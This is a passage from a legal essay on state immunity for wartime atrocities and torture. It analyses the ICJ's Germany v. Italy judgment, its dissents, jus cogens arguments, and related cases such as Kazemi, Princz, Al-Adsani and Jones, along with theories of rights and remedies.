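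Giorgio Gaja, whom Italy chose as judge *ad hoc*, thought the Court had undervalued the statutes. He pointed out that a state breaks international law if it wrongly denies immunity, so other governments should have protested if the nine legislatures had gone too far (Gaja, 2012, *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Gaja*). He saw no sign of such protests. He also found the special treatment of armies hard to justify. A state may reasonably agree to special rules for foreign troops it invites, but it is much less clear why an invader should enjoy an immunity that overrides the jurisdiction of the country it has invaded.

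The absence of protests is weaker evidence than Gaja suggests, because governments had little reason to object to applying the statutes to wartime conduct when nobody had done so. The Court's reasoning has a similar weakness. It relied partly on the absence of any statement by a state that custom denies immunity in such cases, but most governments had probably never considered the question.

Gaja concluded that the law contained a "grey area" in which states could take different positions without breaking it. For massacres and torture on the forum state's territory, he thought the gravity and rank of the violated norms removed any remaining doubt about the right to hear a claim. On this view, the Court should have examined the Italian decisions one by one and would have found at least some of them lawful.

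The majority and Gaja disagreed largely about what to do when the evidence is limited. The majority began with a general rule of immunity for sovereign acts, so any uncertainty about an exception favoured Germany. Gaja thought uncertainty left Italy free to act. The majority's approach is less persuasive here than it would be for a wholly new exception, because nine legislatures had already enacted this one, most of them in words that cover harm done by soldiers as well as by drivers.

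The case law of the European Court of Human Rights does not settle the matter either. In *McElhinney v. Ireland* (2001), the court accepted Ireland's decision to grant the United Kingdom immunity over a British soldier's conduct on Irish territory. Three dissenting judges (opinion reproduced on Lexploria, a legal database) thought the exception in the European Convention on State Immunity reflected generally recognised rules, although the treaty bound only eight states. The majority asked only whether Ireland was allowed to grant immunity, not whether refusing would have broken the law.

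### The gravity of the violations (paragraphs 81–91)

Italy's other arguments applied to all the victims, wherever Germany had seized them. It argued that a state loses immunity when it commits serious violations of the law of armed conflict. (It also relied on the peremptory rank of the norms that Germany had broken, an argument that the Court rejected in paragraphs 92–97.)

The Court first reasoned that immunity protects a state from having to stand trial, so a judge must decide on it before hearing the evidence. If immunity depended on whether the state had committed a grave crime, the judge would have to try the case to find out whether it could be tried. If an accusation were enough to remove immunity, any competent lawyer could defeat it by wording the claim the right way.

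This is a difficulty in most cases, but not in Ferrini's, because Germany had admitted the crimes. The Court acknowledged that the admission was unusual but said only that it did not change the sovereign character of the acts. Tamoud (2025), in *Goethe, Homeless in Rome?*, adds that national courts already look at the facts before they rule on immunity, because they cannot otherwise tell a commercial act from a sovereign one. France's Court of Cassation has said that a judge must assess a plea of immunity in light of the substance of the dispute.

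The comparison is partly fair. To decide whether a contract for boots is commercial, a judge can usually assume that the claimant's account is true and ask what kind of act it describes, without finding out whether the army actually failed to pay. A rule based on gravity would work the same way only if an unproved accusation of torture were enough to remove immunity, which is the result the Court wanted to avoid. A narrower rule for admitted crimes would not have this problem, although it might discourage states from admitting them.

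The Court also relied on state practice. It found that courts in Canada, France, Slovenia, New Zealand, Poland and the United Kingdom had rejected arguments like Italy's. Neither immunity convention contains an exception for grave violations. In 1999, a UN working group decided that the issue was not "ripe enough" to codify, and no state then proposed adding such an exception to the draft convention. The United States had removed immunity for torture and some other acts in 1996, but only for countries that its government designates as sponsors of terrorism. In 2012, the Court found no equivalent in any other state's legislation.

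Italy weakened its case when it told the Court that it was "not clear at this stage" whether a general exception for international crimes would emerge. The Italian Court of Cassation had relied in *Ferrini* on the British proceedings against Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, but the International Court considered that case irrelevant because it concerned the criminal prosecution of a former head of state. It also stressed that it was ruling only on the immunity of states, not on criminal cases against their officials.

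### Last resort (paragraphs 98–104)

Italy's most sympathetic argument was that its courts could hear the cases as a last resort because the victims had no other means of redress. Germany's compensation schemes had excluded many of them, and German courts and the European Court of Human Rights had rejected the internees' claims.

The Court called it "a matter of surprise — and regret" that Germany had denied the internees compensation because of a status it had once refused to recognise. It nevertheless rejected the argument that immunity depends on whether the victim has another remedy, because it found no statute, judgment or treaty that supported it. The Court accepted that its ruling might leave the Italian claimants with no court to hear their claims, and suggested that the two governments negotiate.

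The Court also gave a practical reason, which is the best defence of its decision. After a war, states normally settle claims through a lump sum paid by one government to another. The payment rarely covers all losses, and the receiving government may spend it on roads and factories instead of distributing it to victims. If victims who received nothing could later sue, the paying state might pay twice for the same injury. Governments would then have less reason to agree on a lump sum, and a peace settlement might remain open for as long as any victim or heir was alive. Germany similarly argued that no Allied country had obtained full compensation for its people's losses, and that the post-war settlements reflected what was economically possible.

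A last-resort rule would also be awkward for national judges, who would have to decide when negotiations had failed and perhaps whether their own government had distributed the money fairly.

But the defence assumes that a settlement covered the claims, and the Court expressly left open whether the 1947 waiver or the 1961 agreements bound the Italian victims (paragraph 108). If they did, Germany could have relied on them in the Italian courts and won without needing immunity. An Italian judge would then have been interpreting Italy's own agreement with Germany, which is a reason for caution but does not show that anyone had compensated Ferrini for his months of forced labour.

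Judge Yusuf considered the last-resort argument the central issue in the case and thought that the majority had barely examined it. Yusuf (2012), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, remarked that states do not bring disputes to the Court "for expressions of surprise and regret". In his view, governments use lump sums for convenience, to avoid countless private lawsuits and delays in making peace, and this practice does not show that individual victims have no right to the money.

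Under the narrow exception he proposed, a court could set immunity aside only if the foreign state had admitted serious violations and the victims had no remedy through an agreement between states, an international claims body or the wrongdoer's own law. The exception would protect most lump-sum settlements, because victims covered by a settlement could not use it. But it might also have the unwelcome effect of letting a state keep its immunity by denying its crimes.

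Judge Bennouna voted with the majority but would have limited immunity differently. Bennouna (2012), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Bennouna*, argued that a state can claim immunity only if it accepts responsibility for its wrongful acts and is willing to deal with them in some other way, so a state that refused all reparation could lose its immunity. He thought Germany had done enough since the war to keep its immunity but should now extend compensation to the excluded victims. His condition avoids rewarding states that deny responsibility, but a government could satisfy it for years by continuing to negotiate.

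### The combined effect (paragraphs 105–106)

At the hearings, Italy argued that the gravity of the violations, the rank of the rules violated and the lack of another remedy together justified its courts' decisions, even if none was sufficient alone. The Court found no state practice to support this. It also rejected the idea that a national judge could decide immunity by weighing the victims' interests against the foreign state's in each case. Immunity, where it exists, is a right of the foreign state, and a judge has to rule on it before considering the merits.

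Yusuf wanted such a balance. Where the rules on immunity are unsettled, he thought judges should ask whether granting it serves a legitimate purpose and is proportionate to the harm to the victim. Bennouna called the majority's view of the judge's task "mechanical". The advantage of the majority's rule is that a foreign government can know in advance whether it will have to defend itself, and its immunity does not vary with the sympathies of judges in the country it has injured. The disadvantage is that no fact about the victims can affect whether a state is immune, not even Germany's agreement that they had suffered a crime.

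### How the Court counted

The majority's conclusions depend heavily on its survey of national judgments. Yusuf objected that these judgments were few and contradictory, and asked whether custom was "a question of relative numbers". He also said the Court gave an impression of "cherry-picking", because it had treated some disputed exceptions as customary law while citing similar disagreement as proof that others did not exist.

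Some of the judgments also support the Court's conclusion less than it suggested. Tamoud examined the three French decisions and found that none of the claimants had argued that war crimes or crimes against humanity remove immunity. Two had sued under labour law, and the third had argued that forced labour was not a sovereign act. Gaja noted that the French court had not considered the territorial tort exception either. As far as these decisions show, the French courts granted Germany immunity without considering Italy's arguments.

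The Court also quoted a 2002 decision in which the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by the Distomo claimants because states had not yet accepted an exception to immunity for crimes against humanity. As Tamoud points out, the Court omitted the next sentence, which said that Greece could not be required to override immunity against its will. The European Court had decided that Greece did not have to help the claimants, but Germany needed to show that Italy was forbidden to help them. The same applies to *Al-Adsani v. United Kingdom* (2001), in which the European Court upheld immunity for torture abroad by 9 votes to 8.

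Without the French and European decisions, the survey is much thinner. The Canadian and British cases concerned torture outside the forum state, so they bear on gravity but not on territorial torts. For wartime atrocities on the forum state's own soil, the main high court decisions still supporting Germany are those of Poland and Slovenia, and *Margellos*, which was decided by a single vote. This is a modest basis for a firm rule, but Italy had less, since apart from the superseded reasoning in *Distomo* it could cite only its own courts. The criticism is therefore better support for the view that the law was unsettled than for the view that an exception already existed.

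Using past judgments to decide whether a new one is lawful could also keep the law from changing. Krajewski and Singer observe that the judges who first refused immunity for commercial acts knew they were departing from earlier practice. Yusuf gave the example of a 1961 Austrian judgment about a road accident, one of the first to apply a tort exception. He suggested that the exception might never have spread if an international court had condemned the judgment at the time.

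The comparison is slightly too favourable to Italy. A new practice becomes law only if other states accept it, and Germany objected to *Ferrini* throughout, whereas few governments cared much about liability for car accidents. But when the Court ordered Italy to reverse its decisions, it also removed much of the practice from which a new rule might have developed. The Court allowed for change in principle by describing only the law "as it presently stands", but it did not explain how a national court could begin such a change without breaking the law.

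### The votes and the orders

The Court found by 12 votes to 3 that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing the civil claims. Yusuf, Gaja and Cançado Trindade dissented. The remaining findings passed by 14 votes to 1, with only Cançado Trindade against:

- Italy had violated Germany's immunity by the charge on Villa Vigoni.
- It had also done so by declaring the Greek judgments enforceable in Italy.
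- Italy had to ensure, through legislation or by other means, that all decisions infringing Germany's immunity ceased to have effect.

The order covered decisions that were already final under Italian law. The Court again applied the Monetary Gold rule and did not decide whether Greece's courts had themselves violated Germany's immunity in the Greek judgments, because Greece was taking part in the case without being a party. It found instead that an Italian court would have had to grant Germany immunity if the relatives of the Distomo victims had brought their original claim in Italy.

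According to Krajewski and Singer, both governments seemed satisfied, although Italy lost on every contested point. Italy's foreign minister welcomed the encouragement to negotiate. Italy had not defended the charge on Villa Vigoni and had told the Court that it would not object to an order cancelling it. The claimants, who were not parties to the case, had lost the most.

Germany had also asked for an order that Italian courts hear no more such claims. The Court refused, because it presumes that a state will not repeat conduct the Court has declared wrongful. In October 2014 Italy's Constitutional Court refused to give effect to the judgment.

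## Does supremacy entail a remedy? The argument from hierarchy

Italy's argument from rank would have made its other arguments unnecessary. If a peremptory norm defeats state immunity because it is the higher rule, it does not matter where the crime took place or whether the victims had another remedy. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A peremptory norm prevails over any conflicting rule of lower rank.
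2. State immunity is a rule of lower rank.
3. Granting a state immunity for the breach of a peremptory norm conflicts with that norm.
4. Immunity must therefore give way.

The argument is valid, and its first premise restates what peremptory rank means. Almost everyone agrees that immunity is not peremptory, though some scholars doubt that there is a definite immunity rule for a peremptory norm to outrank. Finke (2010), in *Sovereign Immunity*, describes immunity as a binding principle whose scope each state may define within limits set by other principles. Orakhelashvili (2022), in *The Jurisdictional Immunities case 10 years on*, denies that custom contains a general rule of immunity and blames Italy for conceding one. If either is right, Italian courts had more freedom than the International Court allowed them, whatever the rank of the norms Germany broke. But Italy had conceded the rule,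 so the dispute about rank depended on whether immunity conflicts with those norms.

### The Court's answer (paragraphs 92–97)

In its 2012 judgment, the Court found no conflict between peremptory norms and state immunity. It assumed, without deciding, that the prohibitions on murdering civilians in occupied territory and deporting people to slave labour were peremptory. Those prohibitions govern what a state may do to people, while the rules of immunity govern whether one state's courts may exercise jurisdiction over another. The Court considered the immunity rules procedural because they have no bearing on whether the original conduct was lawful. An Italian judge who dismissed Ferrini's claim on grounds of immunity would not be holding that Germany had been entitled to enslave him.

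Italy had itself relied on this classification, arguing that the modern law of immunity applied because immunity is procedural and new procedural rules can apply to old events. The Court agreed, then used the same classification against Italy's argument about rank. According to Talmon's *Jus Cogens after Germany v. Italy* (2012), Germany first called immunity substantive, probably for tactical reasons, and later told the Court that all of international law rests on separating rules of conduct from the procedures for enforcing them.

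Italy argued that immunity conflicted with Germany's duty to make reparation. The Court rejected this argument, holding that the duty is separate from the means of obtaining reparation and that immunity affects only the means. It also doubted that states had accepted full compensation for every victim as a rule that permits no derogation, since they usually agree to lump-sum settlements after wars.

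A weaker version of the argument holds that no ordinary rule may hinder the enforcement of a peremptory norm, even if a state can obey both. In paragraph 95, the Court saw no basis for this. A limit on jurisdiction does not permit anything that the norm forbids, so it is not a derogation. The Court also noted that it had twice let ordinary rules block enforcement, when it declined jurisdiction over the DRC's genocide claim and when it upheld a serving foreign minister's immunity from prosecution.

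The two precedents show that the Court was consistent, but a third decision of the same kind will not persuade someone who thinks the first two were wrong. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2012) complains that the majority simply asserted that nothing in the concept of a peremptory norm displaces rules on jurisdiction. The complaint is fair, but Italy was asking for an additional legal effect, so it had to show that states accepted that effect, and it could point only to its own courts. The foreign courts that had rejected the argument from gravity had also rejected this one, except France's Court of Cassation. In a 2011 case against Libya, that court left the question open because it thought the facts would not justify an exception anyway.

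### Substance and procedure

The Court did not say how to tell a substantive rule from a procedural one. Talmon suggests that substantive rules determine whether conduct is lawful, while procedural rules govern how courts and governments interpret, implement and enforce them. He lists procedural rules that still apply when a peremptory norm is at stake. The International Court needs a quorum of nine judges, even if a state urgently asks it for an order to prevent genocide. The International Criminal Court cannot try someone who was 17 at the time of the crime. A state that obtains a suspect's extradition for theft cannot normally try that person for an earlier genocide.

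These examples seriously weaken the claim that no ordinary rule may hinder enforcement, because few people would abolish any of the rules. They are less useful for assessing immunity, which ends a case however good the evidence is, while a missing judge only delays it until the Court has a quorum. The age limit is a closer parallel because it also excludes a defendant completely, but national courts may still be able to try the teenager.

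A narrower claim about hindrance avoids Talmon's examples. Orakhelashvili's *The Classification of International Legal Rules* (2013) quotes Lord Millett, one of the British judges in the Pinochet case, who thought international law could not create a peremptory crime together with "an immunity which is co-extensive with the obligation it seeks to impose". If only officials can commit a crime, and all officials are immune from prosecution for it, the prohibition applies to nobody. State immunity does not go that far, since it protects a state only in the courts of other states. Ferrini had been unable to obtain compensation by other means, but the law of immunity had not barred those means.

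Orakhelashvili also attacks the classification of immunity as procedural. He points out that the Court treated immunity as a right whose violation made Italy responsible when Germany sued, but as a matter of procedure when Italy relied on peremptory norms. Talmon can answer that procedural rules also bind states, and that a state may be responsible for breaking them. This is correct, but it creates some difficulty for Talmon's definitions, because the rule of immunity determined whether Italy's conduct was lawful, which would make it substantive by his own test. He also counts duties to notify or consult another state as substantive, and accepts that some rules can be classified either way.

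The Court did not need the labels "procedural" and "substantive." Two duties conflict if a state cannot perform both. Italy could refrain from enslaving anyone and still grant Germany immunity. A conflict would arise only if the prohibition of slavery also obliged Italy to hear claims against foreign states by people they had enslaved. Whether it does depends on what states have accepted as part of the prohibition, and calling immunity "procedural" does not settle that.

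Cançado Trindade, a Brazilian judge and former president of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, used a broader idea of conflict. He accepted that there might be no formal conflict, but saw a "material" one because immunity deprived the peremptory norms of their effects. He considered a violation and the duty to repair it an "indissoluble whole", and procedure only a means to justice. He quoted *Hamlet*'s "Words, words, words" in criticizing the distinction between procedural and substantive rules, one of several he thought lawyers were too fond of.

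Cançado Trindade's opinion takes account of what the victims lost, which a test of compatible duties leaves out. His reasoning would also change much more than immunity. If procedure had to give way whenever it prevented justice, it would be hard to defend time limits or the requirement that states consent to the International Court's jurisdiction. He accepted the result for consent, since he criticised the 2006 decision on the DRC's claim for the same reason. But a judge who shares his values may still doubt that states have agreed to such a rule, and Cançado Trindade relied much less on their agreement than on what he called the universal juridical conscience.

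Orakhelashvili tries to show that state immunity and the prohibition of torture conflict in the strict sense. He uses *Jones v. Saudi Arabia* (2006), in which the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, dismissed claims by men who alleged that Saudi officials had tortured them. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the United Kingdom, in granting immunity, "is not proposing to torture anyone". Orakhelashvili replies that the two states agreed to deprive the prohibition of legal effect between them when Saudi Arabia claimed immunity and the United Kingdom accepted the claim. On his argument, that agreement would be a derogation, which a peremptory norm does not permit.

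This overstates what the two states did. The United Kingdom could still demand that Saudi Arabia stop torturing people and compensate British victims, and a treaty between them permitting torture would still be void. Orakhelashvili's point about politics is more convincing. Courts often tell victims to rely on diplomacy, but governments with trade or strategic interests may not help. In Al-Adsani's case, the British government refused to take up his claim against Kuwait, then argued before the European Court of Human Rights that diplomacy would have suited the claim better than a lawsuit.

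Orakhelashvili attributes the distinction to a political preference for keeping certain claimants out of court, while Talmon thinks its critics start from the result they want. Hanna, in *The Substantive/Procedural Distinction*, instead explains it as a way for courts to reconcile global norms with a world divided into sovereign states. *The Political Economy of Jus Cogens*, written while Germany's case was pending, similarly traces disagreements about peremptory norms to different assumptions about the present and future of the international system. These accounts help explain why the debate continues, but the distinction may still be sound even if it is convenient.

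### Recognising or assisting a breach

Other states must not recognise the results of a serious breach as lawful or help to maintain them. The Court held that a state does neither by granting immunity.

English litigation over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait supports the Court on recognition, because the judges granted immunity for part of the wrong without accepting any of it as lawful. In August 1990 Iraqi forces seized ten Kuwait Airways aircraft, and Iraq later issued a decree transferring them to its state airline. The House of Lords held in 1995 that the Iraqi airline was immune for its part in removing the aircraft, because that was a sovereign act. In 2002 it refused to treat the decree as a valid transfer of ownership, because the decree flagrantly violated international law.

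The claim that dismissing a suit assists the wrongdoer is harder to reject if the breach continues. Suppose that Vessia still holds other welders in the shell factory where it enslaved Tomas, and that their families sue in Norland. Dismissing the suit would spare Vessia some pressure, but that does not normally count as assistance. If it did, every state whose courts lack jurisdiction over the factory would be Vessia's accomplice. Norland's courts would be assisting Vessia if they enforced a contract for the shells, because they would be helping it profit from slavery.

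Unpaid compensation is also not obviously a "situation" that states must refuse to recognise. As Talmon explains, a state that has suffered aggression may give up claims for money, for example in a peace treaty, but it cannot validly waive the return of annexed territory, because that would amount to recognising the annexation.

### Article 14 and *Kazemi v. Iran*

States could make a duty to hear victims' claims part of a peremptory norm. Talmon accepts that such a rule could override ordinary procedural rules. The International Court said in 2006 only that no peremptory norm "presently" required states to accept its jurisdiction. In *Jones*, Lord Hoffmann considered whether the prohibition of torture had produced a further rule entitling or obliging states to hear civil claims against other states, but he found no such rule.

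Article 14 of the Convention against Torture comes closest. It requires each party to ensure that its legal system gives torture victims redress and an enforceable right to fair and adequate compensation. It does not say that the torture must have happened in that party's territory. An earlier draft did, but the limit disappeared from the final text without any recorded explanation. The Committee against Torture, the expert body that monitors the treaty, reads Article 14 as covering victims whom officials tortured elsewhere.

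Zahra Kazemi's family tested this reading in Canada. Kazemi, a Canadian-Iranian photojournalist, died in custody in Tehran in 2003 after Iranian officials tortured her. Iran tried only one man, and the court acquitted him. In 2006 her son, Stephan Hashemi, sued Iran, its Supreme Leader and two officials in Quebec for 17 million dollars, on behalf of himself and her estate. The exceptions in Canada's State Immunity Act included commercial activity and injuries in Canada, but not torture abroad.

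The first judge allowed only Hashemi's own claim to continue, because his suffering had occurred in Canada and might have harmed him physically. The Quebec Court of Appeal dismissed that claim too. It relied on *Germany v Italy*, found Article 14 largely ambiguous and held that the Committee's interpretation lacked the force of law. Before the Supreme Court, the civil liberties group BCCLA (2014) argued that Canada's commitment under Article 14 ruled out an interpretation that denied torture victims access to justice.

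In October 2014, the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in *Kazemi Estate v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014) by 6 votes to 1. Justice LeBel, writing for the majority, accepted that the prohibition of torture is peremptory. But he found no evidence of a customary rule giving courts universal civil jurisdiction over breaches of such norms, meaning jurisdiction wherever the events took place. Even if such a rule existed, he thought courts would have to weigh it against state immunity. He saw no contradiction in victims having a right to reparation that immunity prevents them from enforcing in Canada. According to CNW's *Kazemi v. Iran* (2014), a press release from the claimants' side, the majority left it to Parliament to create an exception for torture.

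Justice Abella dissented only about the two officials and would have left Iran itself immune. In her view, customary law allows a state to grant foreign officials immunity for torture but does not require it to. She also thought that civil jurisdiction over torture abroad would not damage the respect that states owe each other's legal systems, since states already accept universal jurisdiction to prosecute torturers.

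The majority's reading of Article 14 is probably the better one, although the text could support the other. Article 5 of the Convention specifies in detail when states must establish criminal jurisdiction over torture, including torture abroad by a foreigner who is later found on their territory. If the negotiators had wanted an equally wide duty to hear civil claims, they could have modelled it on Article 5. Article 14 also does not mention immunity. The Committee said in 2012 that immunity granted "in violation of international law" conflicts with the duty to provide redress, but this leaves open when a grant of immunity violates international law.

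If the Committee's broader reading prevailed, and states also understood Article 14 to remove immunity, victims would not need the argument from hierarchy, because the parties to a treaty can give up their immunity towards one another by ordinary agreement.

### Implied waiver

A different theory in the United States started from waiver. The country's Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 removes immunity if a state has waived it "either explicitly or by implication". In a 1989 article in the *California Law Review*, Adam Belsky, Mark Merva and Naomi Roht-Arriaza proposed that a state impliedly waives immunity when it breaks a peremptory norm. They argued that a state accepts these norms as a condition of belonging to the international community, and cannot claim the privileges of sovereignty for conduct no sovereign has a right to engage in. The practical advantage was that American judges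 could apply a phrase in their own statute. The Greek Supreme Court used a similar idea in the Distomo case.

Hugo Princz brought the leading American case. He was a United States citizen living in Slovakia when the authorities there arrested his family in 1942 and handed them over to the Germans. His parents and siblings died in the camps, and he worked as a slave labourer for German companies. West Germany refused him compensation in 1955 because he had been neither a German citizen nor a refugee. He sued Germany in 1992.

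In *Princz v. Germany* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Princz by 2 votes to 1. It held that a state waives immunity by implication only if it has indicated in some way that it is willing to be sued, for example by agreeing to arbitration, and that Nazi Germany had not done so. The court also worried that the theory would bring claims from around the world into American courts and disrupt relations with governments that had replaced the guilty regimes. Judge Patricia Wald dissented because she thought Germany had waived its immunity by committing crimes it must have known it might one day have to answer for.

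The majority had the better view of waiver. A waiver is a choice, and a government that commits atrocities in secret has not chosen to answer for them abroad. A judge who calls the crime a waiver is removing immunity as a penalty, which requires a rule authorizing that penalty. The waiver theory therefore doesn't avoid the question of whether such a rule exists, as it was supposed to. A federal appeals court in New York reached the same result in 1996, when relatives of people killed in the Lockerbie bombing sued Libya.

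Princz did eventually receive money. In 1995, after pressure from Congress and the White House, Germany agreed to compensate him and a small group of other American survivors.

### Whether such crimes are sovereign acts

State immunity protects sovereign acts, so claimants have also argued that torture and enslavement cannot be sovereign acts. Cançado Trindade took the purest form of this view. He argued that the German crimes were *delicta imperii* (crimes of state), neither sovereign nor commercial acts, and that no immunity existed for them. Italy knew of the theory but did not adopt it.

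Courts usually answer that the distinction depends on the power a state used. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), an American engineer said that Saudi police had tortured him after he reported safety defects at the hospital where he worked. The US Supreme Court held that even a monstrous abuse of police power is an exercise of a power peculiar to states. *State Immunity and Statutory Exceptions* (2022) notes that the House of Lords likewise treated torture as a sovereign act in *Jones*. The Quebec Court of Appeal relied on the legal definition of torture, which requires the involvement of someone acting in an official capacity. Kazemi's treatment, however cruel, could not meet that definition and also fall outside official activity.

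An act can be the state's without being sovereign, as when a state railway buys coal. One common objection to the theory is therefore mistaken. According to this objection, if an atrocity is not a sovereign act, it is not the state's act at all, and the victim has nobody to sue. The real difficulty is that a state can commit a crime by using either public power or the powers of a private person.

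Forced labour is the best case for the claimants, since a private company can also work people to death. Princz argued that Germany had acted commercially when it hired him out to industrial firms. The appeals court did not decide this question, because it found that the work lacked the direct effect in the United States that the statute required. The argument is more plausible for the contract between the camp and the factory than for the arrest and deportation that put him there. It would also help only some victims, and not the families from Civitella, because a massacre is not a commercial act.

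### Is a right without a remedy still a right?

All these arguments owe some of their appeal to an old legal maxim, *ubi jus ibi remedium* ("where there is a right, there is a remedy"). The English judge Sir John Holt put it more strongly in 1703, in a case about a man whom officials had prevented from voting, when he called it a vain thing to imagine a right without a remedy. Cançado Trindade similarly wrote that without victims' access to justice there is "no credible legal system at all". If the maxim were a truth about what rights are, the victims' right to reparation would itself imply that some court must hear them.

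The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen came close to holding this. He thought that a legal duty exists only where the law attaches a sanction to the opposite conduct, and that a person has a right in the technical sense only if they can set that sanction in motion, typically by suing. On this view, Ferrini would have had no such right in a country whose courts had to dismiss his claim, and would merely have benefited from Germany's duty.

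Kelsen's theory is of little use to claimants, however. It makes a right depend on whether the law already provides an action, so they cannot use it to show that the law provides one. Kelsen also thought that international law was real law, because states could answer violations with reprisals or war. On his view, the prohibition of slavery could have a sanction even if no court would hear a slave's claim.

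In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that being under an obligation differs from being likely to suffer for disobedience. People can treat a rule as a standard, criticise those who break it and demand compliance, even if nobody has organised a system of punishment. He applied this to international law, which for most purposes lacks such a system. His account fits the German case well. Germany admitted that its wartime acts were unlawful, and neither the admission nor the unlawfulness depended on whether Italy could seize Villa Vigoni.

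Hart's theory of rights gives the claimants more support, because he thought that the fullest kind of legal right lets its holder control another person's duty by insisting on it, waiving it or suing over its breach. Vessia has a real duty not to enslave Tomas, but if only Norland's government can press the claim and may trade it for a gas pipeline, Tomas has little control over that duty. He has reason to say that the law protects him without treating the claim as his own. This is a serious defect, but the prohibition is just as binding.

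The philosopher Onora O'Neill asks instead who must provide what a right-holder claims. In *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996) and later work, she distinguishes rights against interference, which everyone must respect, from rights to goods and services, which remain indeterminate until institutions assign someone the duty to provide them. A person who claims a right to food cannot say who has violated it if nobody in particular had the duty to supply it.

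Her distinction separates two rights that victims' lawyers often combine. The right not to be tortured clearly binds every state, since each must refrain from torture. The right to have a foreign court hear the case is closer to a right to a service. Someone has to pay the judges and find the witnesses, and it is not clear whether that duty falls on the victim's home country, the country where the torturer owns property or every country at once. The state that committed the torture clearly owes compensation, but that does not determine which other state must provide the court.

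Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, objects that this is too strict a test for rights. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004), he argues that a right can be genuine before anyone has worked out exactly who must do what, and can be a reason to build the institutions that would secure it. People who campaigned against slavery did not have to wait for courts that would free slaves. Sen's reply gives Kazemi's son a good reason to ask the Canadian Parliament for a remedy, but it does not show that Canadian judges already had the power to grant him one.

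## The right of access to a court, and Italy's refusal to comply

Kazemi's son lost in Canada because the prohibition of torture, whatever its rank, does not oblige states to hear civil claims about torture abroad. Other claimants have looked for that obligation in the right to bring a dispute before a court. This right covers disputes over wages or property boundaries as well as torture, so a claimant who relies on it does not have to prove that a peremptory norm defeats immunity. The claimant also accuses the forum state of closing its courts, rather than accusing the foreign state of torture.

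### The European Court of Human Rights

Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing when someone's civil rights are in dispute. It does not mention access to a court, but in 1975 the European Court of Human Rights held that it implies a right of access, because the guarantee is useless to a person who cannot get a hearing at all. States may restrict access, for example through time limits, if they pursue a legitimate aim by proportionate means and leave the essence of the right intact.

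Sulaiman Al-Adsani, a British and Kuwaiti national, went to Kuwait in 1991 to help defend it against Iraq. A sheikh related to the emir blamed him for the circulation of private sex tapes. Al-Adsani said that guards at a state security prison beat him for several days. He said the sheikh later had his head held under water in a swimming pool containing corpses, then set fire to petrol-soaked mattresses in the room where he was confined. He spent six weeks in hospital in England and sued Kuwait in the English courts, which dismissed the claim because of state immunity.

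In *Al-Adsani v. United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court first held that Article 6 applied, because English law recognises claims for assault and immunity stopped the courts from hearing Al-Adsani's claim without abolishing it. The restriction had the legitimate aim of maintaining good relations between states by complying with international law. The Court reasoned that the Convention must fit with the rest of international law as far as possible, so a state that grants immunity in line with generally recognised rules does not, in principle, restrict access to a court disproportionately. The Court accepted that the prohibition of torture is peremptory but found no firm basis for an exception to immunity in civil cases.

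The proportionality test in *Al-Adsani* is therefore much weaker than it sounds. The majority asked only whether customary law recognised the immunity, and did not weigh what Al-Adsani had lost against what the United Kingdom gained from good relations with Kuwait. If customary law did recognise the immunity, neither his burns nor his lack of another remedy could change the result. A claim based on the right of access thus still depended on the question of custom, which it might have avoided.

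The vote was 9 to 8. Six of the dissenters, in an opinion by Judges Rozakis and Caflisch, argued that a lower rule could not protect Kuwait from the consequences of breaking a higher one. This is the argument from hierarchy, and it leaves the same gap between a ban on torture and a duty to hear claims about it. Judge Loucaides added a different objection, that any immunity was disproportionate if judges applied it automatically, without weighing the interests on each side. His approach would have given the right of access some force of its own, but it would also have made immunity less predictable.

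Judge Pellonpää, who voted with the majority, worried that under the dissent's approach, the countries that had accepted the most refugees would have had to hear those refugees' claims against the governments they had fled. He also saw no obvious reason why a norm's higher rank would defeat immunity from suit but not immunity from execution. The worry about refugees was probably exaggerated, because a state can still require a case to have some connection to its territory. In *Naït-Liman v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court held by 15 votes to 2 that Switzerland could refuse to hear a Tunisian refugee's claim over torture in Tunisia because the claim lacked such a connection.

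The right of access does help claimants when a state grants another state more immunity than customary international law requires. In *Cudak v. Lithuania* (2010), a switchboard operator at the Polish embassy in Vilnius had complained of sexual harassment and lost her job. Lithuania's courts granted Poland immunity, and the European Court found a violation of Article 6 because customary law no longer protected states from most claims by such employees.

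### The *Jones* cases

Ronald Jones said that Saudi officials had tortured him during 67 days of detention in 2001. In England, he sued Saudi Arabia and one of the officials, and three other men brought similar claims against officials. In 2004 the Court of Appeal dismissed the claim against the state but allowed the claims against the officials to continue, partly because it thought that blanket immunity for officials might be disproportionate under Article 6. In 2006 the House of Lords unanimously dismissed all the claims.

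Lord Bingham doubted that Article 6 applied at all. An earlier British judgment had reasoned that a state does not deny access to its courts when international law gives it no access to grant. If this is right, a court has no power over an immune state to begin with, so there is no restriction for a proportionality test to assess. But a foreign state can waive immunity, and the court can then hear the case without any new grant of jurisdiction. This suggests that the court had the power all along and that immunity prevented its use. Despite his doubts, Lord Bingham was willing to assume that Article 6 applied, because Al-Adsani's case had established that it did.

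The men then went to the European Court, which upheld immunity for Saudi Arabia and its officials by 6 votes to 1 in *Jones and Others v. United Kingdom* (2014). It treated the International Court's 2012 judgment in *Germany v. Italy* as authoritative on customary law. The International Court had cited the European Court's judgment in *Al-Adsani* as support, so each court was relying partly on the other. The European Court was less certain about officials. It saw some emerging support for an exception for torture and told governments to keep the matter under review, but held that claimants could not yet avoid a state's immunity by suing its officials.

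The European Court kept to this approach in *J.C. and Others v. Belgium* (2021). Twenty-four people had sued the Holy See, alleging that Catholic priests had sexually abused them as children. The Belgian courts treated the Holy See as a foreign state and granted it immunity. The European Court found no violation and repeated that the absence of another remedy does not by itself make immunity disproportionate.

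### Judgment 238/2014

The Italian Constitutional Court relied on the same right but applied Italy's constitution, which does not have to yield to customary international law in the same way.

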